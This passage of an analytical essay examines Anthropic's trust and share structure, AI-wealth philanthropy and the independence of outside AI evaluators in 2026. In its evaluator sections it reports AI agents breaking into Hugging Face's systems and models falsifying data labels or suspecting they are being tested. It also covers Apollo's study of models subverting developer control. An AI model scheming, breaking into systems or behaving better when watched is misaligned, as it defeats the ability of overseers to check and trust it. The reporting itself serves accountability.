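The Trust had the right to choose Kreps's successor, so management did not impose the delay. The trustees may have struggled to find a suitable person without commercial ties to Anthropic, which does business with much of the economy. Even so, five months is a long time to go without a majority that took almost three years to assemble. In October, loops urged the trustees to "really get on filling that vacant seat".

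There is no sign that the empty seat had been filled by early December. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL in late October, named Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in the senior roles held by outside directors. It is also unclear whether the new certificate that Anthropic adopted for its listing kept the tie-breaking rule. If the seat is still empty and the rule still applies, the Trust has the right to choose a majority of the board, but its appointees cannot win a vote that the chief executive and his allies oppose.

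### The listing and the five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and sold its shares the following month at $83 each. In the final prospectus it estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held alongside it, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The listing left the company with five classes of common stock:

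| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
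| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Class F was new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders were about to have extra votes for the first time. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan. The seven co-founders in the plan are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, though the company told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

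The Class F share does not have a fixed number of votes. If all the other stock entitled to vote on general matters has V votes, and Class F has F votes, then F must be 50.1% of the total:

F ÷ (F + V) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004 × V

Class F therefore carries about 1.004 votes for every other general vote. If the other holders have 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion. At $83 a share, the $117 billion that Anthropic kept corresponds to about 1.4 billion new shares. If all of them had votes, Class F would have gained the same number of votes plus nearly 6 million more. The founders can therefore never lose their majority by selling or giving away stock.

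The founders also hold Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven has about 240 million, and that 846.8 million Class N shares amount to about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the founders own about a tenth. Some of the 17 billion have no vote, so the founders hold at least a tenth of the Class A vote. Adding a tenth of the remaining 49.9% to their 50.1% gives them about 55% of the general vote. Anthropic warned in the registration statement that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

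A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A stockholders vote 60% to 40% against. The Class F votes are then also split 60% to 40% against, and the proposal fails. Public investors can decide a general vote only when the founders lack a majority.

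The change mostly took power from investors. The Trust kept its four seats, but the founders' votes now decide who fills the other three, including the one Anthropic created in 2023 to guarantee investors a director. This matters to the Trust because a director who answered to investors might sometimes have sided with its appointees, for instance over a reckless release that threatened the share price. The founders can now replace any of those three directors who does so.

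Investors and suppliers still have influence that does not depend on votes. Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing, and Zinner reports that Anthropic can ask Google for up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but its money and computers helped defeat the directors. Anthropic is less exposed to any one backer because it has several large suppliers and a lot of cash.

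Listing also affected how Anthropic nominates directors. Nasdaq ordinarily requires a listed company to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts companies that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company because the independent Trust elects a majority of its board. It used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic stated in its registration statement that the Trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Executives make decisions about training and releasing models, under the board's supervision. The Trust's closest link to those decisions is the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the Trust. Neither has a background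 in AI research, so they depend on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to explain what a worrying test result means.

### Who can overrule or end the Trust

Anthropic provided ways to change the Trust from the beginning. The trustees can agree on a change with the board or with the other stockholders, and Anthropic expected to make most changes in one of these ways. But a large enough majority of stockholders can also alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the Trust gained board seats. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the arrangement, describe this stockholder power as a failsafe against the trustees' actions.

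Anthropic's announcement did not give the size of that majority. The Longterm Wiki, a database that AI software helps to check, lists it as 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. It also lists an alternative route, through majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. These entries are machine-made and can contain errors. If the 75% figure is right, the threshold should have risen after November 2025, as Anthropic had promised it would.

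The certificate of incorporation in force in early October 2026 contained no such failsafe. Loops found that it allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. Loops concluded that the power to dissolve the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The registration statement added a role for employees. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them. Part of this power comes from an employee vote that can decide who holds one designated seat among the Trust's four. Because the Trust's majority is a single vote, its opponents can defeat it by winning that seat, without abolishing the Trust.

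The founders' new votes may also have changed who controls the original failsafe, which was meant to protect investors from the trustees. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's because a large majority of investors could terminate the Trust if it went wrong. That was before the founders had Class F stock. If ending the Trust took 75% of the general vote and Class F counted towards it, investors could not end it without the founders, since all the Class A stock together has 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, which is about half of the Class A votes, and they already own at least a tenth of the Class A votes.

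These assumptions may not match the final terms. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because changes require substantial agreement among several parties. This gives the Trust some protection, since founders, employees and outside stockholders will not always want the same thing. But they are most likely to agree when the trustees threaten the value of everyone's shares, which is also when the Trust would be doing what Anthropic created it to do.

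The balance will change as founders leave. A majority of the remaining founders decides the Class F vote, which takes four people when there are seven founders, three when there are five, and two when there are three. Two people could therefore control more than half of the general vote in a company worth over a trillion dollars. Once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, the Class F share disappears.

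Class A stockholders would then elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so an investor who bought most of the stock could not replace all the elected directors at one annual meeting. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone who did not care about its mission would acquire the Class T share. In that case, according to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit purpose.

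### The dispute over its power

Critics have long complained that outsiders cannot read the documents that govern the Trust. Besides the trust agreement, loops pointed to a "Voting Agreement" between Anthropic's stockholders, which the Trust appears to have signed. It might require the trustees to choose directors in a particular way, or it might be harmless. Loops argued that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public see who controls it, and hoped the listing would lead to the agreements being published. Securities law required Anthropic to explain a good deal about its governance in October 2026, but the Trust had by then existed for three years.

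The trustees' backgrounds also raise doubts. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, but no trustee since Christiano has made a career of AI safety research. The four current trustees have led a health charity, a think tank, a central bank and large projects in astronomy. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

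There is a case for trustees of this kind. Their main task is to choose directors and support them under pressure, and Bernanke has more experience than most AI researchers of running an institution that powerful people want to influence. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and is used to judging technical claims outside his own field. But the trustees also have to recognise when a director is failing. If executives and directors assure them that a model is safe, at least one trustee needs to know which questions to ask, especially as the company may withhold some information from the trustees.

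Cuéllar's move into management may make future trustees less independent, because a trustee who hopes for a similar offer has a reason to avoid conflict with the company. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar himself favoured management while he was a trustee. Anthropic bars trustees from owning shares so that they will not profit from its decisions, but a senior job at such a valuable company can also be worth a great deal. A waiting period of a few years between leaving the Trust and joining the company would remove most of this incentive.

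Stubbs's earlier dealings with Anthropic are less worrying. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that, as an adviser at Harvard, he helped obtain access to AI models, including Claude, for staff and students in arts and sciences. He gave up that role before Anthropic announced his appointment, and nothing indicates that he personally gained from the arrangement.

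The most serious objection is that other people can take the Trust's power away. Knowing this, trustees may avoid using that power, and directors may not take them seriously. Anthropic answers that the structure is an experiment and that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". It wanted the Trust to be hard to get around while the stakes were high, but also wanted to be able to change the design if it turned out badly. If nobody could change the Trust, it might end up controlled by careless or incompetent trustees who choose their own successors and whom no voters, stockholders or regulator could remove.

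This is a good argument for having some escape route. Events at OpenAI in 2023 support it, because nobody could lawfully overrule the board that came close to destroying the company. An employee vote on one board seat gives staff a more orderly way to object than threatening to leave together. The argument is weaker as a defence of who holds the power to overrule Anthropic's trustees. The people most able to do so have very large financial stakes in the company, while the trustees have none. At the offer price, each of the seven founders owned stock worth about $20 billion, and many employees also own shares.

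Anthropic wrote in the registration statement that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI partly over safety, and they have pledged to give away most of their stock. If they remain as cautious as they say they are, their votes will protect the company from investors who want it to move faster, and the Trust will seldom need to oppose them. But their votes will do little for the public if the founders themselves become reckless. Only the Trust could check them then, and they would have a majority of the general vote and the sympathy of many employees.

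### What the Trust is known to have done

The Trust's influence is clearest in its appointments to Anthropic's board. The Trust has appointed four directors, none of them Anthropic employees or investor representatives, and three were still serving in October 2026. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah singled out their work on appointments. According to Kahn, the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those about AI risks. Neither the trustees nor the company publishes this advice.

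There is no public record of the Trust removing a director, or of its appointees outvoting management on a model release. It is not known whether the trustees or their appointees were involved in Anthropic's decisions to pause some tests in the summer of 2026 and to delay part of a model's training. OpenAI's safety committee has a slightly better documented record, having formally requested delays twice.

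The creation of Class F was probably the most important decision about Anthropic's governance since 2023. The Trust's appointees must have had a chance to influence it, because Delaware law requires a board to approve a change to the certificate of incorporation before stockholders vote on it. The Trust had appointed three of the six directors at the time. They may reasonably have thought that founders with secure votes would be better for the mission than investors with growing influence. The trustees may also have bargained for something in return, such as a Class T share that never expires. But neither the trustees nor their appointees have publicly explained their views on the change, and the Trust did not fill its fourth seat before the board had to consider the change.

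## Donors whose money comes from AI company shares

Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to own its shares, but many donors who fund AI safety work do. Some of them invested in Anthropic in its first two years, and its co-founders and staff have since promised to give away far larger sums. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Much of the money for studying the dangers of AI therefore comes, or will soon come, from people and organisations whose wealth rises with the value of AI companies.

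Funding from a donor that owns AI company shares creates a conflict of interest even if the donor never threatens anyone. Suppose a fund owns $3 billion of Anthropic stock and gives a research group $10 million a year. If the group publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 1%, the fund loses $30 million, three times its annual grant. The fund's managers may want to know the truth anyway, but the researchers can also calculate that loss, and they will need another grant next year.

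### Early holders of Anthropic shares

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had earlier backed DeepMind. Tallinn has described investing in AI companies as a way to displace investors who care less about safety, but he has also worried that even a careful developer adds to the competition. The early investors bought a claim on profits and a say in electing part of the board, but no veto over what Anthropic built. Their agreements provided for the committee that became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so they knew it would eventually choose most of the directors.

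Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round and in an earlier one. Longterm Wiki estimates that he put in $20 million to $50 million and that he owned 0.8% to 2.5% of Anthropic in January 2026. Even if new shares have since reduced his stake to 0.4%, it would be worth about $6 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's listing. In a CNBC interview that Newsio reposted, Moskovitz said he had bought a majority of Asana, the software company he co-founded, because it was the best way to invest to support his philanthropy. The same reasoning could apply to his Anthropic stake, and it explains why a donor who doesn't want luxuries can still care about a share price.

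Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Longterm Wiki reports that they moved only part of the stake, worth $500 million. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received it. They can't keep the gains on the transferred shares, but a higher share price still means more money for the causes they support.

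The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes that do the most good per dollar, and he also funded efforts to reduce the danger from AI. Dario Amodei has said he saw enough warning signs to sell Bankman-Fried only non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable arm stopped paying grants, and safety groups that had counted on them had to look for other funding.

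FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay customers and other creditors. About two-thirds of the stake sold for $884 million, according to Fortune, and the rest for roughly $450 million. The largest buyer in the first sale was an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government. The managers had a duty to get a good price and no reason to look for a buyer who cared about AI risk, so an investor's concern for safety may not carry over to the next owner of the shares.

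### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Moskovitz and Tuna on their giving and works with other donors. Pollard reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism. It also funds journalists who cover the AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder.

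Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic go beyond Moskovitz's investment. Its co-founder and former leader, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. While he held both positions, he had a fiduciary duty to Anthropic and helped decide which work on regulating AI companies received money.

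Open Philanthropy usually managed such ties rather than avoiding them. In its 2017 grant to OpenAI, for example, it disclosed its staff's personal connections and went ahead. Disclosure and recusal are the standard tools, and they work well when one employee has a conflict over one grant, but not for someone in Muehlhauser's position, because almost any grant on AI policy could affect Anthropic. If the donor's own wealth is in Anthropic, nobody at the grantmaker can escape the conflict through recusal.

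Some critics within effective altruism worry more about a general bias toward Anthropic than about improper grants. People who expect large donations from Anthropic's staff might criticise the company less, judge OpenAI more harshly, or favour regulations that suit Anthropic. They could do so sincerely and without being asked.

Coefficient's defenders can answer that Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety research before Anthropic existed, and that many of the people who founded or joined the company already shared Open Philanthropy's views. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that money changed anyone's mind. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has also argued that philanthropy should help create safeguards for AI because governments move slowly. He said of the companies that "you don’t necessarily want them regulating themselves", according to Semafor's *Coefficient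 Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

The concern will grow as the amounts of money do. Semafor calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Berger told an audience in July 2026 that Coefficient "might grow a lot", though he did not expect it to dominate. If Anthropic's staff become major donors to Coefficient, transferring one couple's shares to a nonprofit will no longer do much to separate Coefficient from Anthropic.

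### What Anthropic's founders, staff and company have promised

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave three sets of promises a public price. The table shows their value at the offer price of $83 a share, using figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which takes them from TechCrunch, the Associated Press and the company's filings.

| Promise | Value at $83 | Is it binding? | Who chooses the recipients | When shares can move |
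|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their stock | $112 billion | No | Each founder | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Staff gifts and the company's match | About $66 billion | Yes, once a charity or donor-advised fund has the shares | Mainly the employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | The fund has its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | Anthropic's board, for now | No timetable |

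Anthropic's seven co-founders made the largest pledge. The company's *Form S-1* (2026) calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder who gave nothing would break no legal duty. Dario Amodei defended the pledge in January 2026 as a response to inequality, warning of wealth so concentrated that it "will break society". The founders have not named recipients and are not obliged to support AI safety.

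Anthropic's founders can also give away nearly all their stock without losing control of the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a founder helps decide how to cast the 50.1% founders' vote as long as they keep 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. This has a safety advantage, because a founder who had given away 98% of a $20 billion stake would lose far less personally by delaying a dangerous model, although the charities holding the donated stock would lose instead. Critics may still find it troubling that someone could control a company while owning so little of it.

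About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one and those pledged by newer employees one to one, so a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of stock directs $4 million to charity. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged $23 billion and would draw about $53 billion in matching stock. That average match of 2.3 to 1 implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher rate.

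Weinberg observes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic pays the match in new stock, so other shareholders bear the cost through smaller stakes. The company recorded a $541 million expense for the programme in 2025. Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Employees cannot take shares back once they are in the account, but they can recommend grants indefinitely. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so some of it may take years to reach a working charity.

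On 18 October, Anthropic announced its own contribution in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, with up to 2% more each time the company's value rises by half. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) reports from the filing that the share price must close above each milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and that the board can still decline to add anything. From a starting share price of $83, the milestones are about $125, $187 and $280. If the board added the full 2% each time, the fund would hold about 11% of a company worth about $5 trillion.

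The fund has weaker legal safeguards than a charitable endowment because it is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Charity law does not require its assets to be used for a public purpose, and no attorney general supervises it as a charity. Anthropic's board will decide on distributions until it adopts a governance structure for the fund. Anthropic says it chose this form to move easily between kinds of giving, such as large grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

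Anthropic also promised that the fund's shares would not be used for lobbying or political giving. The promise does not cover the company's other money, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### The OpenAI Foundation as a grantmaker

The OpenAI Foundation has already received its shares, and charity law requires it to use them for its mission, but it has difficulty turning them into grants. OpenAI made only $7.5 million in grants in 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In December 2025 the Foundation announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits working in areas such as civic engagement, job training and teaching people about AI. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called this "an embarrassingly small amount" for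 an organisation with OpenAI's resources.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Jacob Trefethen, who had led health and science grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, runs its programme on life sciences and curing diseases. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme, which supports technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. A third programme helps charities and communities use AI, and the Foundation has also announced grants on jobs and the economy. In September it announced projects on public health data, forecasts for small farmers and voice technology.

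Not For Private Gain (2026) compares the $1 billion with the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which it values at close to $200 billion:

$1 billion ÷ $200 billion = 0.5%

5% × $200 billion = $10 billion

American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. By that standard, the OpenAI Foundation would have to spend ten times what it has planned. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to fulfil the $25 billion commitment it announced at the restructuring. Not For Private Gain describes this pace as hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's prediction that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

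The Foundation can fairly reply that it is legally a public charity, so the 5% rule does not apply to it, and that its stake is mostly paper wealth, because OpenAI is not yet listed and the shares are hard to sell. To raise $10 billion, the Foundation would have needed a larger sale than either of the staff share sales in 2025 and 2026, which were about $7 billion each. A new grantmaker can also waste money if it spends before it has staff who can judge proposals.

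These replies may explain slow giving in the first year, but they would be less convincing if it lasted a decade. Congress imposed the payout rule partly to stop donors from claiming tax benefits for money that sat in a foundation indefinitely, and the same thing could happen at a public charity whose wealth comes from one company. The Foundation could sell some shares in each tender offer or borrow against them. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits, wants it to diversify in case AI valuations fall.

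Selling shares would also make the Foundation more independent, because it would have less to lose when its safety committee delayed a model. It could sell ordinary shares and keep its power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but other stockholders would then find it easier to gather the votes to remove those directors.

### What the money should pay for

Donors with AI fortunes disagree about how much of their money should go to AI. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired many effective altruists, told Pollard that the new wealth was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026. Anthropic's examples for its Public Benefit Fund concern workers who lose their jobs to AI. Community groups want OpenAI's charity to spend more on the people in California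 and elsewhere whom its products will affect.

The case for funding health and poverty programmes is that their benefits are near-term and measurable. A charity that distributes malaria nets can count them, and researchers have tested how many lives they save. Nobody can say how much a grant for AI safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. People who prioritise severe AI risk reply that a small reduction in a danger to everyone could be worth more than any health programme, and that far fewer donors fund this work. They can also appeal to the OpenAI Foundation's mission, which concerns AGI. Using AI to cure diseases fits that mission, but so would spending much more to prevent AI from causing disease.

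Health grants also avoid a conflict of interest, an advantage that the debate tends to overlook. A malaria charity does not assess AI companies, so money from Anthropic or OpenAI shares cannot distort its judgment of them. The conflict is worst when AI wealth funds work on AI risk, the work that most needs independence. But if donors avoided the conflict by giving only to health, safety researchers would be short of money or dependent on the few remaining donors.

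Choosing projects within AI safety raises the same difficulty. Zaremba knows the technology well, but he co-founded OpenAI, whose models create some of the risks his programme addresses. He could fund excellent work on defending hospitals against hackers without funding anyone to ask whether OpenAI should have built the hacking tools. A June article in Fortune (2026) about Claude Corps, an Anthropic fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, reported one interviewee's view that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms rather than leave it to AI companies.

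A company can also benefit when its charity pays for something the company would otherwise have paid for itself. Not For Private Gain cites RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies. If OpenAI would have contributed without the Foundation, the Foundation's money saved the company an expense without adding anything for the public.

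### Will recipients criticise the companies that fund them?

Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, said the OpenAI Foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" no matter how much it spends. When OpenAI offered $2 million for research on AI's harms, some critics called it "grantwashing". They thought small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unexamined. Bracy and these critics were judging incentives, and none of them identified a grantee who had softened a finding.

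The best-documented case, however, suggests that a grantee can still press its funder. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition and received $450,000 from OpenAI's charity. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. PICO stayed in the coalition and said it would keep pressing for more grants. This is a mild test of a grantee's independence, though, because asking a funder to give more is easier than asking it to stop selling its product.

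Transformer mapped Anthropic's links with effective altruism, including Karnofsky's, while Coefficient was paying most of Transformer's costs. It also disclosed the funding, so readers could discount its reporting if they chose.

OpenAI's documented pressure on critics has come through the courts, not through grants. It subpoenaed nonprofits during the Musk lawsuit, including the San Francisco Foundation, whose chief impact officer, Judith Bell, said that OpenAI's charity and company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the foundation for local nonprofits. Bell had criticised OpenAI ten months earlier, so Anthropic's money cannot explain her criticism. A fairer test of the money's influence will come if Anthropic does something the foundation would have criticised before the pledge.

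Self-censorship is hard to prove or rule out because it leaves so little evidence. If a researcher drops an awkward question before applying for a grant, there is no rejection letter to point to. Silence doesn't prove fear either, since some grantees think Anthropic is doing well. A more informative test would compare how often the same organisations criticise Anthropic and its competitors for similar conduct, before and after the new money arrives. The comparison could start with the summer of 2026, when models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems, though OpenAI's incident was larger.

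Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several funders helps a safety group less if they all hold Anthropic stock, because a fall in the price would hurt them all at once. Donors can better protect the groups they fund by selling shares before they make grants and paying for several years in advance. A group that already has three years of cash can publish a report that damages an AI company without first checking whether its donors own shares in that company.

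## Outside evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them. To test an unreleased model, it has to get the model and enough computing power to run its tests from the developer, and it usually has to agree with the developer on what it may publish.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. As worded, this rule does not exclude donations from outside investors whose wealth is in AI shares.

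METR accepts "significant free tokens", which let it run companies' models without charge. If the companies stopped providing them, METR would have to find money to pay for access or test less. Its policy is to remove conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant assessment.

Refusing company money also makes hiring harder. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, explains that METR needs people who understand how the newest models are trained, so it has to compete for staff with the companies it assesses. Evaluators and developers therefore recruit from the same small group of researchers.

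Transluce, which studies behaviour such as deception in AI models, is also a charity. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model as it works, is a business that OpenAI has reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers to pursue unintended goals. It also sells a product called Watcher, so an AI company whose models Apollo tests could also be its customer.

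### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier leading models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch had not disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until the day of that announcement.

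Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a "holdout" set of 50 problems that Epoch reserved for checking OpenAI's results. In January 2025 Epoch was still preparing that set, and the project's leader said Epoch could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on the set.

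An Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had limited what Epoch could disclose, and Epoch should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. It said it had not used them to guide o3's development.

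Even if OpenAI kept its promise, its access weakened the benchmark. A developer that has the questions and answers can use them to choose between versions of a model without training on them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so. After the complaints, Epoch published who owned the problems and who could see them, so readers can take OpenAI's involvement into account. It also continued work on the holdout set, which lets Epoch check a score without having to trust OpenAI.

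### Testing on a company's terms

METR used to describe its role modestly. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying it had piloted "informal" testing procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

By early 2026 several developers were giving METR their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited written reasoning, for a joint assessment. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

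OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol that June. METR (2026) stated at the start of its post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. OpenAI could therefore have blocked or altered the findings, but readers don't know whether it asked for changes.

Companies will not share secrets with an evaluator that leaks them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover AI companies' secrets as well as METR's funding and its relations with those companies. Some of the information outsiders would need to judge METR's independence may therefore be confidential.

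A company can also limit an evaluation by giving the evaluators little time. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of OpenAI's Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also stated in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, though OpenAI could still truthfully say that an outside group had tested the model.

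### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research examined what the agents had done. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

Even if the three investigators had worked every day from the disclosure until publication, each would have had to read about 650 items a day to cover the agents' 70,000 messages and files, so they must have relied on samples, software or both. They also needed OpenAI's cooperation, because it held the records of the agents' reasoning.

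METR's rule against company funding suggests that OpenAI did not pay METR's two staff members, but the rule may not have applied to the Redwood contractor. Only two months earlier, OpenAI had held a right of approval over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had the same right in August, it approved a report that embarrassed it. If it did not, it let outsiders see sensitive records without controlling what they wrote. Either would count in OpenAI's favour, though with a right of approval it might have removed material before publication.

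The outside report gave the public information that OpenAI had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found it far more revealing than OpenAI's own technical report. He wrote that OpenAI's report mostly failed to answer the most important open questions and showed little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. But the outside investigators arrived after the damage was done, when OpenAI was under heavy public pressure to explain itself. An evaluator who wants to examine a model before anything has gone wrong has less leverage.

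### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research used the incident to argue for embedding external evaluators in AI companies. It pointed out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators could also examine a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use.

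Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessments, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

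On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks:

- Apollo is to place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
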